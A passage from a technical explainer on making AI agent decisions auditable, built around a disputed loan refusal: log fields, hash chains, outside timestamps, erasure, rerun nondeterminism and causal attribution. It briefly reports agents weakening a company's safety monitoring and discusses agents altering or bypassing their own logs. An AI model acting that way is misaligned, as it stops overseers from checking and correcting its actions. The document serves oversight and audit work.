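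Personal data is a harder problem because, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge, a complete log can conflict with the principle of collecting no more of it than necessary. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but don't establish which of these preserves enough detail for an audit. Proposition 1 offers some guidance. If the lender redacts the income figure, nobody can check the affordability rule, so restricting access to that field would be safer than removing it. The lender could redact details that no rule used, such as a phone number, but a rerun would then no longer use exactly the same text.

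The record below is based on the five conditions and the ways prompts, tools and explanations can change or disappear. Not every field applies to every step, but the log should include a marker when a field is empty because nothing happened, so readers don't mistake the empty field for missing data.

| Field | Question it answers | Example from the March run |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier, step number, start and end time | Where does this step belong? | Second model call, 3 March |
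| Complete text sent to the model | What did the model read? | The prompt, application, tool definition, January note and income reply |
| Source and version of each prompt layer | Which rules applied, and who wrote them? | Version 41, with a 35% limit |
| Anything the software shortened or removed, with the replacement text | What had the model lost from earlier steps? | Nothing removed |
| Model requested, model that answered, settings and agent software version | What produced the output? | The exact model name and temperature |
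| Complete output, with any reasoning or summary available | What did the model decide, and what reason did it give? | Refusal, because 36.0% exceeds 35% |
| Tool name, address, definition and reported version | Which tool did the agent call? | check_income, as defined on 3 March |
| Exact arguments, original reply and any error | What did the tool receive and return? | The applicant's number and €2,140 |
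| The supplier's request identifier and stated method | How could someone trace the result further? | "Average of three payslips", if the supplier reports it |
| Chain of people, agents and skills behind the step | Who or what started it? | An employee, the loan agent and the affordability skill |
| Retries, blocks and approvals, with what the reviewer saw | Was this an ordinary step, and did a person check it? | First attempt, with no human review |
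| Rules checked and their results | Did the step comply? | Limit exceeded, so refusal allowed |
| Links to the earlier items that the step used | Where did its inputs come from? | The reply from the income call |
| Integrity code for the record | Has anyone changed it since? | A code calculated when the step ended |

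## How can a reviewer know that the log is complete and unaltered?

Suppose the loan applicant complains to a regulator in September, and the lender hands over the log it has kept since the March run. A reviewer needs to know whether anyone has changed the log in that time and whether it was complete to begin with. Cryptography can reveal changes fairly reliably, but to find events that were never logged, the reviewer usually needs a record kept by someone other than the lender.

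### Four levels of protection

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) grades log protection on four levels. The last column of the table below shows the gaps that remain at each level.

| Level | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Entries sit in an ordinary file or database | Anyone with write access can change them unnoticed |
| Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but won't delete or reorder old ones | The reviewer has to trust whoever runs the storage |
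| Hash-chained | Each entry's hash depends on the entry before it | The log's owner can recalculate the whole chain |
| Signed | The system also signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them | Whoever holds the secret key can sign a false version |

A signature can reveal only edits made after a log is signed. If the lender first signed its March log in August, the signature wouldn't show whether anyone had edited the log in between.

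Few agents reach the upper levels. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined harnesses, the programs that run the loop around the model, and found a tamper-evident audit trail in 5% of them and no audit trail in 40%. Some newer software does better. For example, Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control layer that keeps an append-only, hash-chained log of every tool call.

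### A three-record chain worked by hand

In a hash chain, the program calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the previous hash. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for one such system:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th record in a fixed format, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. SHA-256 is tedious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a much weaker function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the record, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 10.

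| Record | Calculation in March | Hash in the log | Recalculated after an edit to record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The limit is 35% | 7 × 10 + 35 = 105 | 05 | 05 |
| 2. The tool returned €2,140 | 7 × 5 + 2,140 = 2,175 | 75 | 7 × 5 + 2,310 = 2,345, so 45 |
| 3. The agent refused, at 36% of income | 7 × 75 + 36 = 561 | 61 | 7 × 45 + 36 = 351, so 51 |

Suppose somebody changes the income in record 2 to €2,310, which makes the refusal look like the agent's mistake. When the reviewer recalculates that record's hash, the result is 45, but the log has 75. If the person has also replaced 75 with 45, record 2 passes, but the recalculated hash of record 3 is now 51 instead of 61. To hide the edit, that person has to recalculate every hash from the changed record to the end of the log.

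This function has only 100 possible results, so an editor could also look for a different income with the same hash, such as €2,240, which also gives 75. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

### What a valid chain can hide

The lender owns the log, so it can make the same changes the editor in the example would have to make. If it replaces 75 with 45 and 61 with 51, the chain passes every check, and only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 61, would notice. Requiring the lender to sign the records doesn't prevent this, because it can sign the new ones with its own key.

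Deleting the end of a log is even easier, because the first two records still form a valid chain without record 3. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but not at the last record, because no later record held its hash. They also tested ten forks, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log that match up to some point and then differ. The chain exposed none of them, because each version is valid by itself.

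Records can also disappear by accident. In Shaw's example, an agent gets permission to refund $450 and pays it, then the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of records. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still valid. Shaw reproduced this by letting the database confirm each record before saving it to disk. Crashes in five runs lost seven decisions that the system had already announced, yet every chain passed verification.

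A system can avoid missing records by saving each decision before sending it to the agent. Shaw tested this order in 70 runs, covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, and found no announced decision missing from the log. If the system couldn't save a record, it gave no decision, and an agent configured to be strict then didn't make the call. The log also contained decisions that came too late to be useful, including 4,548 that arrived after the agent's two-second deadline. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent carried out every action the log shows as allowed.

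A chain also can't show whether a record was true when the program wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the coding agent aider so that its harness wrote false records during the run. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

A harness that records accurately can still record false data from a tool. If the applicant earned €2,310 in March but the income company mistakenly reported €2,140, the chain proves only that the lender's log has contained "€2,140" since it was recorded. That still helps a reviewer, who knows to look for the error at the income company.

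### Outside timestamps and public logs

If the lender had given the final hash to an outsider in March, it could no longer rebuild its chain unnoticed. The outsider could be a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the time it received it. If the authority signed "61" on 3 March, a log whose final hash is now 51 can't be the original. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, the hash reveals very little about the applicant, and one hash can cover thousands of records.

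Systems often combine those records in a Merkle tree, which lets a reviewer check one record while the other customers' records stay private. With eight records, the program hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four, then two, and finally a single hash called the root. To prove that the March refusal belongs to the batch, the lender gives the reviewer that record and three hashes, which are enough to recalculate the root. For a batch of 100 records, the lender would need to provide seven hashes.

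A timestamp authority will sign any hash it receives, so a dishonest lender could get timestamps for two versions of its log and later show a reviewer whichever one suits it. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of these hashes, makes this riskier for the lender. Anyone can check that today's list still contains yesterday's. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. If a lender submitted two conflicting hashes, both would be visible, but someone would have to check the list to notice them.

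Publishing the roots on a public blockchain has a similar effect without requiring the parties to agree on who runs the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by comparing ten forks with the published roots, and detected all ten. They estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. A lender and its regulator can choose a timestamp authority instead, which would probably be cheaper and easier to explain. The paper didn't test these alternatives against each other.

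None of these methods protects a record until the lender sends its hash to an outside party. If the lender logs one event per second and sends a hash for each batch of 100, it has up to 100 seconds to rewrite a record, or up to a day if it sends one hash daily. An outside timestamp also can't reveal that an event was never logged.

### Who should write the record

The agent shouldn't write its own log. A model's account of what it did can leave out important factors, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the log too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The software around the model can instead record the exact text of each call and reply, and store the log and the signing key where the agent can't access them.

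*HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at five points that an agent has to pass to act: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, changes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries. If the tool recorder's entries run 1, 2, 4, the reviewer knows that entry 3 is missing, even if nobody can recover what it contained. But an action that avoids all five points leaves no gap in the numbers.

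Even so, the software surrounding the model, called the harness, provides only one account of what happened. Dai and colleagues checked 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. One of these, the widely used coding agent SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

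Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. In one study, researchers altered one place in each of 115 records and asked people and language models to judge whether a record had been changed. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. One model detected 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals.

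The researchers got much better results by keeping a second log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. They compared the two logs in both directions to find entries that might have been omitted from the harness's log or invented. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The test used short programming tasks in a controlled environment. An operator that ran both logs could alter both, so the second log is most convincing when another organisation keeps it.

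A reviewer can compare the lender's log with records held by others. If the income company billed the lender for 31,000 lookups in March and the log contains 30,998, two calls are missing, and matching the request identifiers would show which ones. The applicant has the refusal letter, and the model provider may have stored the requests it received, unless the lender asked it not to. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copies matched the outside log exactly.

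A reviewer's conclusions depend on the claim being checked. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's signed log is valid and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server delivered four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth through an unlogged route, or an employee who shares the account might have sent it. The reviewer needs another record that identifies the sender to determine which happened.

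For one of the other emails, the agent's log contains a click on a confirmation button. The firm's rule requires an approval on a separate authorisation server for that recipient and attachment, but the server's complete log has none. That email disproves the firm's claim. To confirm the claim, the reviewer would need independent records covering every email in the period, so an honest firm with ordinary logs may be unable to prove that it followed its rule.

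### Aegis and its signed records

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how the Aegis gateway, which checks tool calls before they run, signs each record and links it to the previous one in a SHA-256 chain. This puts Aegis on the highest of the four levels. The log includes calls that Aegis blocked and calls that a person reviewed, so a reviewer can see attempted as well as completed actions.

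Aegis's good test results come from small samples. The researchers built all 48 attacks from published techniques, and Aegis looks for 22 known patterns, so blocking all 48 is weak evidence that it would stop new kinds of attack. Even if the 48 were a random sample of attacks, a gateway that misses 6% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of blocking them all. All six false alarms among the 500 harmless calls were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, so a company whose agents write many such queries could see a much higher rate.

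The tests also didn't include any attempt to alter Aegis's log or get around it. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis doesn't stop calls made outside the software it monitors, and those calls wouldn't appear in its records either. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for another gateway that produces signed records. That is longer than Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds but still short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

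### Approvals and releases

A perfectly protected log of the March run could show that the agent used version 41 of the prompt without showing that anyone had approved it. If the approval is recorded in an ordinary document, the lender could write that document in September and backdate it to February.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, the January 2026 paper by Ojewale and colleagues that contained the mortgage chatbot scenario, proposes a tamper-evident trail that covers a model from the selection of training data through adaptation, testing and release to monitoring. The trail records approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them alongside the technical events. The paper includes a small open-source library to show that teams can add such a trail to their existing tools.

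In its medical scenario, a hospital finds that several patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up, and that an AI assistant had drafted many of their visit notes. The log of a single visit would not contain everything investigators need to know: which version of the assistant was active at each visit, how its templates had changed, and who had approved its use beyond the first group of doctors.

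Nian and colleagues point out that the trail's event types include the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, but not tool calls, retries or delegated tasks. An operator of agents therefore needs both the trail of approvals and a log of each run. A version identifier in each run's record can link the two if the trail uses the same identifier for the same prompt.

### When the log is gone

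Sometimes only the agent's final text survives, for example when an employee has pasted it into a report. Implicit execution tracing, the method mentioned earlier for identifying which agent wrote each passage, is designed for this case. It places a signal in the text as the model writes it.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer which agent wrote each part of a text. Before a model picks each token, it gives every possible token a score. The method slightly changes these scores according to the agent's secret key and the preceding tokens, so each agent favours certain tokens in a pattern that readers don't notice. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the text, calculates how well each stretch fits each agent's pattern, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

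The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a separate test, the researchers removed all names from the transcript and asked which agent had caused a failure. Accuracy there was 22% to 24%, partly because the question is harder. Even with the names in place, the same procedures were right in only 33% to 54% of cases.

The method assumes that every agent cooperates, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. The researchers didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove the signal or forge another agent's. The signal could help a reviewer decide whose logs to ask for, but at these rates it would be weak evidence for blaming anybody.

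### Storage, secrets and the right to erasure

The cryptography itself adds little storage or time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event for their full system, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain log. At 10,000 model calls a day, the full system would store about 5 megabytes, far less than the prompts themselves. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports taking less than one microsecond to add a record to its chain.

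Making sure that each record reaches the disk before the agent continues takes more time. Each record has to wait for the one before it, so on a laptop Shaw's system handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation. That would still allow about five million decisions a day. The lender in the example would never notice the limit, but a company with thousands of busy agents might need several chains.

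Secrets, such as passwords and access keys, are a more serious problem. An agent may put one in a tool call, and a log that nobody can alter will preserve it for years. The operator should remove secrets before the program calculates the hash and leave a marker in their place, because removing them later would break the chain. If a secret is logged anyway, the safest response is to replace it so that the logged one no longer works.

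Keeping personal data in a hash-chained log creates a conflict with the GDPR. The law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but a hash chain is designed to make any deletion visible. The lender can refuse an erasure request while another law requires it to keep the record, but that reason no longer applies once the retention period ends.

The usual solution is to keep the personal data out of the chain. In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain contains only a short record of each event, including a hash of its full content. The content is encrypted with a separate key for each event and stored elsewhere. To erase an event's content, the operator destroys its key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups, while the chain remains valid. Separate keys also let the operator show a reviewer three events out of a thousand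 without revealing the rest.

The system derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted event key. The operator therefore has to destroy the batch key too, after saving the other customers' records under new keys. A separate master key for each customer would probably make this easier for a lender.

The hash that stays in the chain can also reveal information. Monthly incomes in whole euros have only a few thousand plausible values, so if "€2,140" is hashed by itself, anyone who has the hash can recover the income by hashing each value until one matches. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator destroys that number along with the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the operator keeps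 data, and on whether the remaining details, such as times and tool names, can still be linked to a person.

Once the key is gone, nobody can reconstruct the decision, and a dishonest operator could use "erasure" to get rid of an embarrassing record. The log should therefore record the date of each erasure, the reason for it and the employee who approved it, but not the erased data.

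## Can rerunning the agent show what caused the decision?

To find out whether the January note about seasonal workers influenced the March refusal, the lender has to rerun the case without the note and see whether the result changes. But an agent may decide differently on a second run even when nobody has changed anything.

### Why the same case can come out differently

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

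Rerunning a model on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce its answer, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

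The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the last ones. A model server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends partly on the batch's size. The lender's result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at that moment.

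Such differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but each token becomes part of the input for the next one. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers a small model produced alone with those it produced in changing batches. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. Models that reason at length have more opportunities to diverge. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing only the batch size and the number and type of chips shifted one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

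A rerun in September has two further problems. The first is that the provider may have updated the hosted model, so *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agent runs, treats a rerun a month later as a new experiment. If the provider has retired the model, the lender can only test a different one, which shows what that other model would do. An operator that runs an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights. The second problem is that the income tool now returns a different figure, €2,310.

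### Making a model repeatable

Thinking Machines also tested a fix, replacing the relevant programs on the chip with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical, but the new programs were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant version, or 42 after some improvements.

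By January 2026, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, had adopted this approach. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for repeatable output slowed every request in the batch. With 11 requests running, the total speed fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. They suggest the slowdown may be why people use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification. Their system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, and redoes any part that doesn't match. Only requests that need repeatable output go through the check.

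*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead fills each batch up to a constant size, which produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant software. Its guarantee applies only while the hardware, software and number format stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the programs that schedule requests and reuse earlier calculations must also behave identically each time. An operator that wants to repeat a run exactly therefore has to preserve all these conditions as well as the model's weights.

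Few operators can show what caused a decision by rerunning an agent that uses a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, reran a simulated customer-service agent, and four of the model calls had exactly the same input as before. None of the four produced the same output, although the requests included the same random seed, a number that is supposed to fix the random choices. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 calls produced the same output. These samples are small and cover only one hosted service, so other providers may do better.

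### How often whole runs repeat

A small chance of variation at each step can make a long run unlikely to repeat. If an agent takes 20 steps and each repeats independently with probability 0.98, the whole run repeats with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. With 100 steps, the probability is about 0.13. To repeat a 20-step run 95% of the time, each step would have to repeat about 99.7% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and some hardly ever vary, but longer runs still have more chances to diverge.

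However, runs that diverge can still reach the same decision. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, July 2026) tested two agents on 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions and 50 invented errors in financial data, running each case three times. For each case, it measured the share of runs that gave the most common result.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
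| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, because the most common result always includes at least one run. A score of 45% therefore means that in many cases every run was different. Some differences were trivial, such as the wording of a reason, but others affected the evidence. In one case, all three runs of Claude Sonnet 5 called the same tools and escalated the same error. Two runs found a record of 50 similar cases, but the third searched the history of past fixes with different words and found nothing.

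If the lender reruns the March case and gets another refusal, that doesn't show that the agent refused for the same reason both times or that the log is complete. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record, then deleted all the tool calls, and the records still matched one another perfectly.

An earlier paper, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), explains that such percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the number of runs. Suppose an agent gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that all runs agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% with three runs but only 43% with eight, although the agent is the same. A supplier that advertises consistent decisions should say how many times it ran each case.

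Restricting an agent's choices probably helps it repeat its behavior. Khatchadourian ran two small models locally on a task that always required the same four tools, and both repeated every usable case exactly, eight times each. All of these tests used synthetic cases, so they don't show how often a bank's agent would repeat itself on real cases.

### Record and replay

An operator can remove much of the variation by replaying saved replies instead of asking the model and tools again. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a system that works like this:

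1. During the original run, save every request to the model or a tool, together with the reply.
2. Later, restart the agent's program with the same task, settings and starting state.
3. When the program sends a request, compare it with the saved one. If they match, return the saved reply. If they don't, stop.
4. At the chosen step, make a change, such as removing the January note, and let the model and tools answer live from there on.

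The lender can also replay the whole run without changing anything. If every request matches the recorded one, the saved replies and the agent's program together account for the refusal. A mismatch would mean that something is missing, such as a prompt layer that nobody saved. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a strict mode that reports the first event that differs. For example, a program that reads the current time would fail this check unless it takes the time from the log.

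But a full replay doesn't test the model, because the model never runs. If the March refusal would happen only once in 100 runs, the replay would still reproduce it every time. *Proof of Execution* (2026) similarly notes that a successful replay shows that a record is consistent with itself, not that outside conditions are still the same.

Replaying only the early steps saves money and reduces variation. In Nakajima's example, somebody who changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run pays only for the steps from 150 onwards. Luan and colleagues tested partial replay on 536 failed runs at temperature 0. Complete reruns reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and partial replays 81%. All three attempts reproduced it in 41% of cases with complete reruns and 52% with partial replay. Partial replay presumably fell short of 100% because the later steps still ran live.

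### When the altered run leaves the recorded path

Suppose the lender removes the January note, and the agent now requests six payslips from the income tool instead of three. The log has no reply to that request. The lender could query the real tool and get September's data, write a plausible reply itself, or stop the test. Khatchadourian recommends setting a rule for such requests in advance. Whichever rule the lender picks, the rest of the run is no longer evidence of what would have happened in March.

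A rerun can quickly diverge from the original run. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's customer-service test, 52 of the 56 model calls in the reruns had different inputs from those in the original run, so the researchers could compare only four. The loan run is easier to test because the refusal comes right after the only tool call.

Restoring the agent's environment can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies matched the saved state exactly and behaved identically to one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of them when it was 20%. This happened because the saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed.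 Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

Chaduvula and colleagues suggest consistency between replays as one check on an explanation of an agent's behaviour. The result with the 24 states shows that replays can be consistent and still wrong, so the lender should compare its replay with the March log and not just with a second replay. It should also compare the individual steps, because every run in that experiment ended with the same final grade and checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem.

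Products also differ in what they can change. In NovaFabric's experimental mode for altered replays, a new model reply affects the rest of the run, but a new tool reply changes only the saved output. A lender that used this mode to replace €2,140 with €2,310 in a tool reply might see no change in the decision because the agent never received the new figure.

### Two causes of one refusal

By September, both the limit and the income figure had changed. Suppose the lender saved everything else and the agent follows its rule exactly, approving any loan that the rule doesn't refuse. Four reruns cover every combination:

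| | Income of €2,140 (March) | Income of €2,310 (September) |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit of 35% (March)** | 36.0%: refuse | 33.3%: approve |
| **Limit of 40% (September)** | 36.0%: approve | 33.3%: approve |

A plain rerun in September gives the approval in the bottom right cell. In March, the agent applied the rule it had to the figure it received, but a reader who sees the approval might think the March refusal was an error or a matter of chance.

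Testing one input at a time works only from the right starting point. If the lender starts from the March run and changes either the limit or the income, the agent approves the loan, so both old values were necessary for the refusal. If the lender starts from the September run and restores only one of the old values, the agent still approves. An employee who ran only the September tests, one for each input, could wrongly conclude that neither input had anything to do with the refusal.

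*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) discusses the same problem for failures that need two wrong steps. If the test starts from the failed run, each step seems fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 200%, but if it starts from a run without the errors, each step seems irrelevant. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, the averaging method behind SHAP. In the loan case, restoring the old limit has no effect if it is done first but produces the refusal if it is done second, so the limit scores one half and the income gets the other half. In a simulated run with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45.

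These halves are a convention for sharing credit. The applicant would find it more useful to know that either a higher income figure or a higher limit would have led to approval. The table also doesn't establish that €2,140 was correct, because a rerun tests what influenced the refusal, not whether the refusal was justified.

Replacing an input is usually better than removing it. If the lender removed the income tool, the agent would lose both the income figure and the ability to check it, and might refuse because it had too little information. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) warns that such tests often assume the rest of the agent's surroundings stay the same, even when the agent sees them through the tool. The replacement must also be consistent with the agent's other information. If the agent had already copied €2,140 into the customer's file, changing only the tool's reply would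 leave it with two conflicting incomes, which never happened in March.

### From a single flip to an estimated effect

Four reruns are enough only if the agent follows an exact rule. Suppose the prompt instead told the model to refuse applicants who would struggle to repay, and the model refused this applicant in 80% of runs. If the lender removed an irrelevant sentence and reran the case once, there would be a 20% chance of an approval, and the lender might wrongly conclude that the sentence had caused the refusal.

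Trying several changes to a step makes it more likely that the step will be wrongly counted as responsible by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) proposes replacements for a step, reruns the later steps, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. With five tries and a 20% chance of success each time, a step that made no difference would be counted as responsible 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

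The solution is to run both versions many times and compare the rates. If p₁ is the share of refusals with the January note, p₂ the share without it, and n the number of runs of each version, the estimated effect and its approximate 95% interval are

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

| Runs of each version | Refusals with the note | Refusals without it | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% interval |
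|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 points | −15 to 95 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 40 points | 12 to 68 |
| 100 | 80 | 40 | 40 points | 28 to 52 |

Running each version 20 times is enough to rule out that the note made no difference, while five times is too few. But even a well-measured 40-point increase in the chance of refusal can't prove that this March run would have ended in approval without the note, because the agent refuses 40% of the time even without it.

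The unchanged version has to be rerun in the same way as the altered one, a control that Canale and Soulis (2026) call a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They restore a simulated office to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action, and let the agent finish the task five times. They then do the same with the original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. Without the placebo, they would credit the replacement with successes the agent would have had anyway.

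Recorded outcomes can be unstable. Of 65 successful runs tested in preparation for the study, only 41 succeeded again in at least four of five continuations from an early point. An operator investigating a single run should therefore measure how often the original result recurs before looking for a cause.

In a long run, changing an early step also gives every later step a new chance to come out differently, so an irrelevant first step can appear to have an effect. Shah's method looks for the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the result, and treats it as the point where the agent committed to that result. Shah tested the method only on simulated runs with known causes and left out real tools with side effects, such as one that sends a payment. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test that needs less computation. It keeps all the earlier steps fixed, edits the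 text the model reads at one decision, and compares only the model's next responses. This would be enough for the refusal, because the refusal is the decision in question.

### Scoring every part of the prompt

The lender may not know which part of the prompt to suspect. It could remove each part in turn and calculate the effect in the same way. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes this as

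ΔU(eᵢ) = U(τ) − U(τ without eᵢ),

where τ is the run, eᵢ is one event or piece of text in it, and U is a score for the outcome. With eight prompt layers and 20 runs of each version, the lender would need 9 × 20 = 180 runs for one decision. The method can also miss a cause that appears twice. If both the tool's reply and the agent's notes contain €2,140, removing either one may change nothing.

ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes random combinations of passages instead. For each combination, it measures how likely the model is to produce its original output, then fits a simple formula:

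score = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Each v is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight w is that passage's estimated influence. The fitting procedure pushes most weights towards zero, so the result is a short list of passages. The method uses the probability of the output, not a count of decisions, so each combination needs only one pass through the model. However, the operator needs those probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide.

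*Tokengeist* (2026) applied this method to conversations between agents and customers, using 64 combinations for each score. Methods that use the model's attention, an internal measure of which earlier tokens it draws on, needed one pass. *Tokengeist* also traces an action back to the text that influenced it, and then to the source of that text. This backward tracing improved ContextCite's results on every measure and for every model tested.

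A simple sum can't fully describe the loan decision, though. If the lender fits one to the four cells of the table, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the old limit and the old income each get a weight of 0.5. The formula then predicts a 25% chance of refusal when only one of them is present, but the true chance is zero. The weights correctly identify the two important inputs but don't show that the refusal needed both.

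Predicted scores are useful mainly for deciding what to test. *TRACER* (2026) trained a model to predict what would happen if an agent kept a particular tool's full output in its prompt instead of a shortened version. When checked against real pairs of reruns, the predictions found 82% of the three most important tools and got the direction of the effect right 84% of the time. About one in six got the direction wrong, which is too many to use the predictions in a letter to an applicant. These figures also concern the later cost of a run, so the accuracy for a loan decision could be different. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls could give reliable estimates for all passages at once, which may eventually reduce the number of calls that direct tests need.

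Giving each passage a single score can also make it unclear which part of an action the passage explains. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an action on a reservation, where a policy explains the choice of tool and another passage supplied the reservation number. The researchers therefore have the auditor state a question first. In the lender's case, the limit and the income would answer why the agent refused, and the application form would answer why it looked up this applicant number.

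Running 180 tests for each of 1,000 daily decisions would be far too expensive, but running them for one disputed decision may be affordable. The lender should run them as soon as the complaint arrives, while the provider still offers the March model.

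## With a full log, can reviewers find the step that went wrong?

The lender would need 180 reruns to test every layer of the prompt behind one refusal, so it helps to know where to look first. A reviewer can read the log of a failed run, without rerunning anything, to identify the step that caused the failure and the component responsible, such as a particular agent or tool. Researchers call this failure attribution, and much of their work tests whether language models can do it.

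### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When, and later papers have adopted its definition of a decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

The corrected run keeps every step before t, and the later steps are assumed to follow correctly from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

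In the longer version of the loan run, the income tool warned that a payslip was missing. Suppose the applicant actually earned €2,310 a month, so repayments were 33.3% of income and within the limit.

| Step | Mistake | If somebody corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool returns €2,140 and a warning | The figure is too low | The agent gets €2,310 and approves |
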